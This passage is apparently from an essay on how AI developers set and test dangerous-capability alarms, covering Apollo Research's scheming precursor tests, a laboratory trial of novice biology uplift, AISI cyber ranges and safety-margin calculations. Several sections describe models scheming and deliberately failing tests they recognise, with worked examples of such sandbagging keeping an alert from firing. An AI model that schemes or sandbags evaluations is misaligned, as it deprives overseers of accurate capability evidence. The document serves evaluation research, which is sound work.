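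But such evidence arrives late. Under the current definition, a model reaches the acceleration level only once it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. The Google DeepMind definition from August 2025 also covered models that *could* be used this way. A trigger that depends on past use avoids distribution mismatch, but the acceleration it is meant to guard against has already begun by the time a model reaches the critical level. Any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold, which again relies on a proxy.

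Outside reviewers have mostly been able to assess how much developers disclose, which is easier than assessing whether their thresholds are right. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven companies. For biological and chemical risks, it found that Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in high detail, and that Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro in moderate detail. It found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. A detailed report lets other experts look for mistakes, but the proxy it describes may still be poor.

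thezvi's criticism concerns the decisions themselves. Developers increasingly run a range of tests and then make what they call a holistic assessment. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if the people in charge only want to appear safe. He considers the practical decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

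Google acknowledges the subjectivity in its framework and attributes it to the immaturity of the science. That reasonably explains why it can't reduce each decision to a number, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the decision to the developer. Google consults outside experts where it considers this appropriate, but its own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and review changes to the framework. The people who set the thresholds can therefore also decide whether a model has reached them, how to respond and whether to change them. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities.

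## Testing whether a trigger predicts the real danger, and setting its margin

An alert threshold depends on the prediction that a model scoring below it will not become dangerous before the next assessment. To test that prediction properly, a developer would need many independent models known to be dangerous, and hardly any exist.

Suppose a trigger has gone off for all five models known to have some dangerous capability. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because a trigger that misses 45% of such models has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row. This assumes the five are independent. If they are successive versions of two models and provide only as much evidence as two independent cases, the limit rises to 78%.

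Responding to an alarm makes its accuracy harder to check. If the developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented one or the model was harmless all along. Evaluators therefore compare the trigger with a closer measure of the danger, such as a later and more direct test, an experiment with people, or a simulated attack.

### A back-test on 22 models

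Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did this with its own early warning tests for *scheming*. A model is scheming when it secretly works towards goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows, two skills it thought a scheming model would need. It used them in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That December, it published tests of scheming itself, which give a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something else.

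Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether the first set of tests would have predicted results on the second. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version. In one test from the first set, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter replaces the word with random characters. In the easy version, the model is told about the filter and where to find its list of blocked words. In the hard version, it gets no hint and has to notice the problem itself.

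The researchers ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. With 100 runs, a measured success rate is usually within 10 percentage points of the true one, so luck in individual runs probably explains little of the result. But extra runs do not add models, so the comparison still has only 22 cases.

For each level of difficulty, the researchers tested 100 pairs of thresholds, combining ten for the early tests with ten for the scheming tests. A miss was a model that exceeded the scheming threshold without reaching the early warning threshold, and a false alarm was the reverse. Some pairs had low miss rates, but often for trivial reasons. In one of Apollo's examples, hardly any models exceeded the scheming threshold of 0.85, so there were few to miss. Many of the pairs that would have been useful, with an early warning threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold, produced misses.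 Apollo judged the miss and false-alarm rates unacceptable for high-risk uses, although it was less worried about the false alarms.

The easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. An early-warning test should be easier than the test it predicts, so that models do well on it first. The easy and medium versions mostly met this condition, but the hard ones did not, because they often depended on a single unexpected insight. Even very capable models often failed to check whether something was altering their output, and scored zero. An alarm based on the hard versions could therefore have failed to go off while models made progress on scheming.

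The early tests may also have measured general ability more than anything specific to scheming. Their scores correlated at 0.82 with an index of general intelligence, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with the index would account for about 67% of the variation in the early tests' scores and 17% in the scheming tests' scores.

Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests. Both sets of tests had flaws. The scheming tests partly measured a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability, so a model that could scheme but didn't would count as a false alarm. This flaw doesn't explain the misses well, because a lack of inclination would lower a model's scheming score.

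Hindsight also made the early tests look better than they would have at the time. Apollo could see that the easy versions were the best predictors, but a developer in May 2024 would have had to guess. With 100 pairs of thresholds and only 22 models, one pair could easily look good by chance, as the best cut-off did in small samples of depression patients. The results are still a good reason to doubt an early warning test that nobody has checked against a more direct one, and any developer with old test results could repeat the analysis with little effort.

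### Expert-level biology scores and a laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). An alarm set at expert performance on those questions would have gone off. But scores on those questions could not establish whether a beginner with access to such a model would succeed at laboratory work.

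*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with biology. Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, ran the experiment, which is also known as the "Panoplia trial". The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers switched off.

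The tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

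Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models may have helped with some of the work. In the language-model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference was slightly too small to be statistically significant. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, more people in the language-model group succeeded.

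Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results across all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models making success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

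The trial is also weak evidence that the models were safe. At the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the language-model group. They overestimated both how much beginners could do without the models and how much the models would add.

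The beginners' lack of manual skill, which the benchmark didn't test because it tested knowledge, seems to be only part of the explanation. It fits the fact that both groups rated YouTube, which can show a technique, as more helpful than any single language model. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) found that the models often gave wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill.

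Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several fragments, and their notebooks showed that they used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 who used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%. Nobody knows how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice.

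The benchmark scores therefore overstated the models' usefulness even for some computer work. A benchmark question usually contains the information needed to answer it, whereas a beginner working on a project has to work out what to ask, what to include and whether to believe the reply. Beginners can sometimes manage this on shorter work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with language models did better on computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet, and even outperformed experts.

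The reanalysis also gives a reason not to rely on the trial's reassuring result for long. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could find a larger effect, even though the best 2025 models already outscored most experts on the virology questions.

Even if a trial found a larger effect, evaluators would still have to estimate what it meant for risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is a judgement that no trial of beginners can check.

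### Short hacking challenges and complete attacks

Evaluators can get closer to the real danger in cybersecurity, because a model can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses short challenges that each test one skill, and *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

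AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes tests of a new Anthropic model on both. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, including results on a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before. The table shows these results alongside those from biology.

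| Narrower test | Result | Fuller test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | o3 beat 94% of experts | Beginners completing the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Expert-level hacking challenges, April | 73% solved | 32-step company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Six longest tasks in the short set, May | All solved every time | 32-step company network and Cooling Tower | Completed in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts |

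The gap is much smaller for hacking than for biology, probably because the model does all the work itself in both kinds of hacking test, whereas in the laboratory it had to work through a beginner. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, solved nearly all of Google's hard challenges but none of the simulated attacks. Models that score high on short challenges can evidently perform very differently on complete attacks.

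Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 73% chance of succeeding at each step on any one try. With a single try per step, the model would complete the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. With two independent tries per step, its chance of completing the attack is 9%, and with three it is 53%. The model's score on short challenges is the same in all three cases, so the result depends almost entirely on how often it can retry a failed step.

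Real defenders reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. As AISI noted in July 2026, its ranges still have no active defenders or defensive software, and they don't penalize the model for setting off security alerts. The results therefore show that the model can attack small, weakly protected networks that it has already entered, but not what it could do against a well-defended one. An alarm based on these ranges might go off too early for attacks on well-defended networks.

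The ranges can also understate the danger because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at that limit, and an attacker could pay for more. The success rates are also imprecise because there were only ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could be due to chance. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

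### Alarms that go off too early or too late

An alarm based on a test of knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm tends to go off too early. If nobody can build a weapon without understanding virology, a model that knows no virology gives little help, so a low score is reassuring. A high score removes that reason for reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so such tests are most useful while models do badly on them.

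In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. A smaller group still distinguishes between models, and recent progress has been concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A developer could move the trigger to those tasks, but would then have to establish what a score on them means for an actual attacker.

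An alarm goes off too late if the test is harder than the danger, as the hard versions of Apollo's early tests may have been. It also goes off too late if the testers get less out of the model than an attacker would. AISI limits each short task to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time, and says the limit understates what the models can do. The laboratory trial may have had a similar problem, since 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result.

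A third cause of late alarms is a model recognising that it is being tested and deliberately doing worse. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model has changed its behaviour, and the evidence on Gemini 4 Argon was mixed. If a model does deliberately do worse, the effect depends on when it recognises the test.

Suppose a model could solve each task 70% of the time but deliberately fails whenever it thinks it is being tested. If this happens at random in half of its attempts, its success rate per attempt drops to 35%, but with ten attempts per task it would still solve almost every task at least once. If it instead recognises the same half of the tasks every time, it will solve at most half of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. Extra attempts therefore help only if the model's recognition varies between attempts. If some tasks always look artificial, the developer needs tasks that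 resemble ordinary work. A comparison with harmless tasks of similar difficulty could also reveal an unexpected drop in the success rate.

Some tests produce both false alarms and missed dangers. A biology exam can set off a false alarm for models whose users are beginners, while missing a model that could help trained scientists in ways the exam does not cover. Moving the threshold can't correct both errors, so the developer has to decide which attacker the trigger is for and may need a separate trigger for the other.

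### Measuring the danger directly

Apollo Research recommends testing the dangerous capability itself where possible before resorting to tests of its components. This is good advice for scheming and hacking, which evaluators can simulate reasonably safely, but a fully direct test for biological weapons would mean helping people make them.

The laboratory trial was therefore a compromise. Participants practised separate tasks in a supervised, already equipped laboratory, and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether someone could set up a laboratory or carry out the complete process. Trials for the most dangerous threats would be harder still. METR points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and that success is harder to define for research nobody has done before.

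Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. A benchmark can be rerun on the next model in a few days, but the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory.

A more conclusive trial would also have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without language models, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate (using a one-sided test at the 5% level). That is more than three times as many per group as the trial had. A longer trial or easier tasks would help by increasing the number who finish, but easier tasks would be less like the real threat.

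METR proposes running trials about every six months and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. This seems the best use of an expensive measurement, because it provides the paired results needed to estimate how wrong the benchmarks tend to be. The approach relies on developers being able to correct a mistake, for example by strengthening the safeguards on a model they keep on their own servers if a later trial finds a problem. They can't do this once they have published a model for anyone to download, so before such a release they would need either the trial result or a much larger safety margin.

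### A worked example of a safety margin

The *safety margin* is the distance between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. It has to allow for progress between tests and for errors in the quick test. One way to calculate it is

alert level = danger level − (growth per month × months between tests) − 1.64 × prediction error

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer believes that models become dangerous at the capability that normally corresponds to 70 points on its quick test. Scores grow by 3 points a month, and the developer tests every three months. The prediction error, which is the typical gap (the standard deviation) between a model's score and the score that its true capability would normally produce, is 8 points. Subtracting 9 points for growth between tests and 13.1 points for prediction error gives an alert level of 70 − 9 − 13.1, or about 48.

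The factor of 1.64 comes from the bell curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. A model that scores just below 48 today would reach about 57 in three months. It would be dangerous by then only if the test had understated its capability by more than 13 points, which has a 5% chance. If the developer allowed only for growth and set the alert at 61, a model scoring just below the alert would have a 50% chance of being dangerous in three months.

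This protection produces a long period of false alarms. At 3 points a month, a typical model line takes more than seven months to go from 48 to 70, and for most of that time the developer would treat harmless models as possibly dangerous. Testing more often or predicting more accurately can shorten this period, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Alert level |
|---|---|
| No change | 48 |
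| Test every month | 54 |
| Scores grow by 6 points a month | 39 |
| Prediction error is 16 points | 35 |
| Prediction error estimated from only five models | 42 |

The last row applies to most developers. With results from only five earlier models, both the average error and its spread are uncertain, so the multiplier rises from 1.64 to about 2.3. Even this figure assumes the five results are independent.

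The growth rate is uncertain too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Over three months, a doubling time of 8 months gives growth of about 30%, and 4.7 months gives about 56%. A margin based on the November estimate would have been too small almost immediately. As the newer version of Mythos Preview shows, a developer should also count the months between a model's release and its last update.

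The most serious weakness is the assumption that a given score will always correspond to the same level of capability. Suppose new tools make models more useful to attackers without affecting their scores on the quick test. The chance that a model just below the alert becomes dangerous before the next test would rise from 5% to 16% if the capability at each score increased by 5 points, to 35% if it increased by 10, and to 59% if it increased by 15. More data from older models wouldn't help, because those models all predate the change.

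The 2026 models that stopped giving beginners the wrong DNA fragments may be a real case of such a shift. If virology scores were already close to their maximum, practical help could improve a lot while the scores hardly moved. The relationship can also shift the other way if a developer trains a model on material resembling the test. The model's score may rise without the model becoming more dangerous, which would set off the alarm too early.

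The margin could gradually become inadequate if successive models recognise the test more often and deliberately fail it. Suppose four successive models can solve 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the tasks, but recognise the test and deliberately fail in 10%, 25%, 40% and 50% of their attempts. They would score 45%, 45%, 42% and 40%. An alert set at 48% would never go off, although the third model had reached the dangerous level, and the developer might conclude that progress had stopped. A falling score from a model that is better at everything else should therefore prompt an investigation.

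### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

The calculation above assumes a developer tests for the whole range of relevant capabilities. In practice, developers often have many tests for moderate capabilities and few for extreme ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how this imbalance delays an alarm. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and estimate a model's danger as the highest level any test has detected. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because they assume tests give no false positives.

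How quickly the estimate catches up depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r, at each level of danger. If r is constant, the chance that a model has passed a threshold without any test detecting it is

chance of no detection = e^(−r × distance past the threshold)

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and let danger rise by one level per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. With constant sensitivity, the better tests detect the crossing after half a step on average and the weaker tests after one and a half steps. The weaker tests have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it.

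They then reduced the sensitivity to 0.1 for everything above level 6, to simulate evaluators running out of resources for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. When they moved the threshold above level 6, that chance rose above 80% with both sets of tests.

The average delay is misleading here because it includes only crossings that the tests eventually detected. When sensitivity was reduced, the weaker tests became much worse at detection, yet their average delay fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the detections they lost were mostly late ones. A developer reviewing past alerts has the same problem, since a record of prompt warnings omits the dangerous models that never set off an alarm.

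Moving the tests higher up the scale doesn't solve this. When Bova and colleagues concentrated testing above level 6 and did little below it, the expected delay grew by about one step because the tests left a gap just above the threshold. The model's danger also rose almost unobserved until it reached the well-tested range. Evaluators therefore need good coverage just below and just above the threshold, and some harder tests in case a model jumps past both.

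By the same formula, an alert must be set about 3/r levels below the dangerous level to have a 95% chance of going off by the time a model gets there. If the sensitivity r is 2, the margin is 1.5 levels, so the alert belongs at 3.5. If r is 0.5, the margin is 6 levels, but the dangerous level is only 5 above the bottom of the scale. No alert level would be low enough, so the developer would have to improve the tests.

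These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured r for a real set of tests. The model also assumes no false positives, so lowering the alert threshold can only help, whereas a real developer who lowers it will get more alarms for harmless models. Bova and colleagues warn that developers working to a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. A developer with a wide margin should expect many false alarms and decide before the first one what evidence would be enough to dismiss an alarm.
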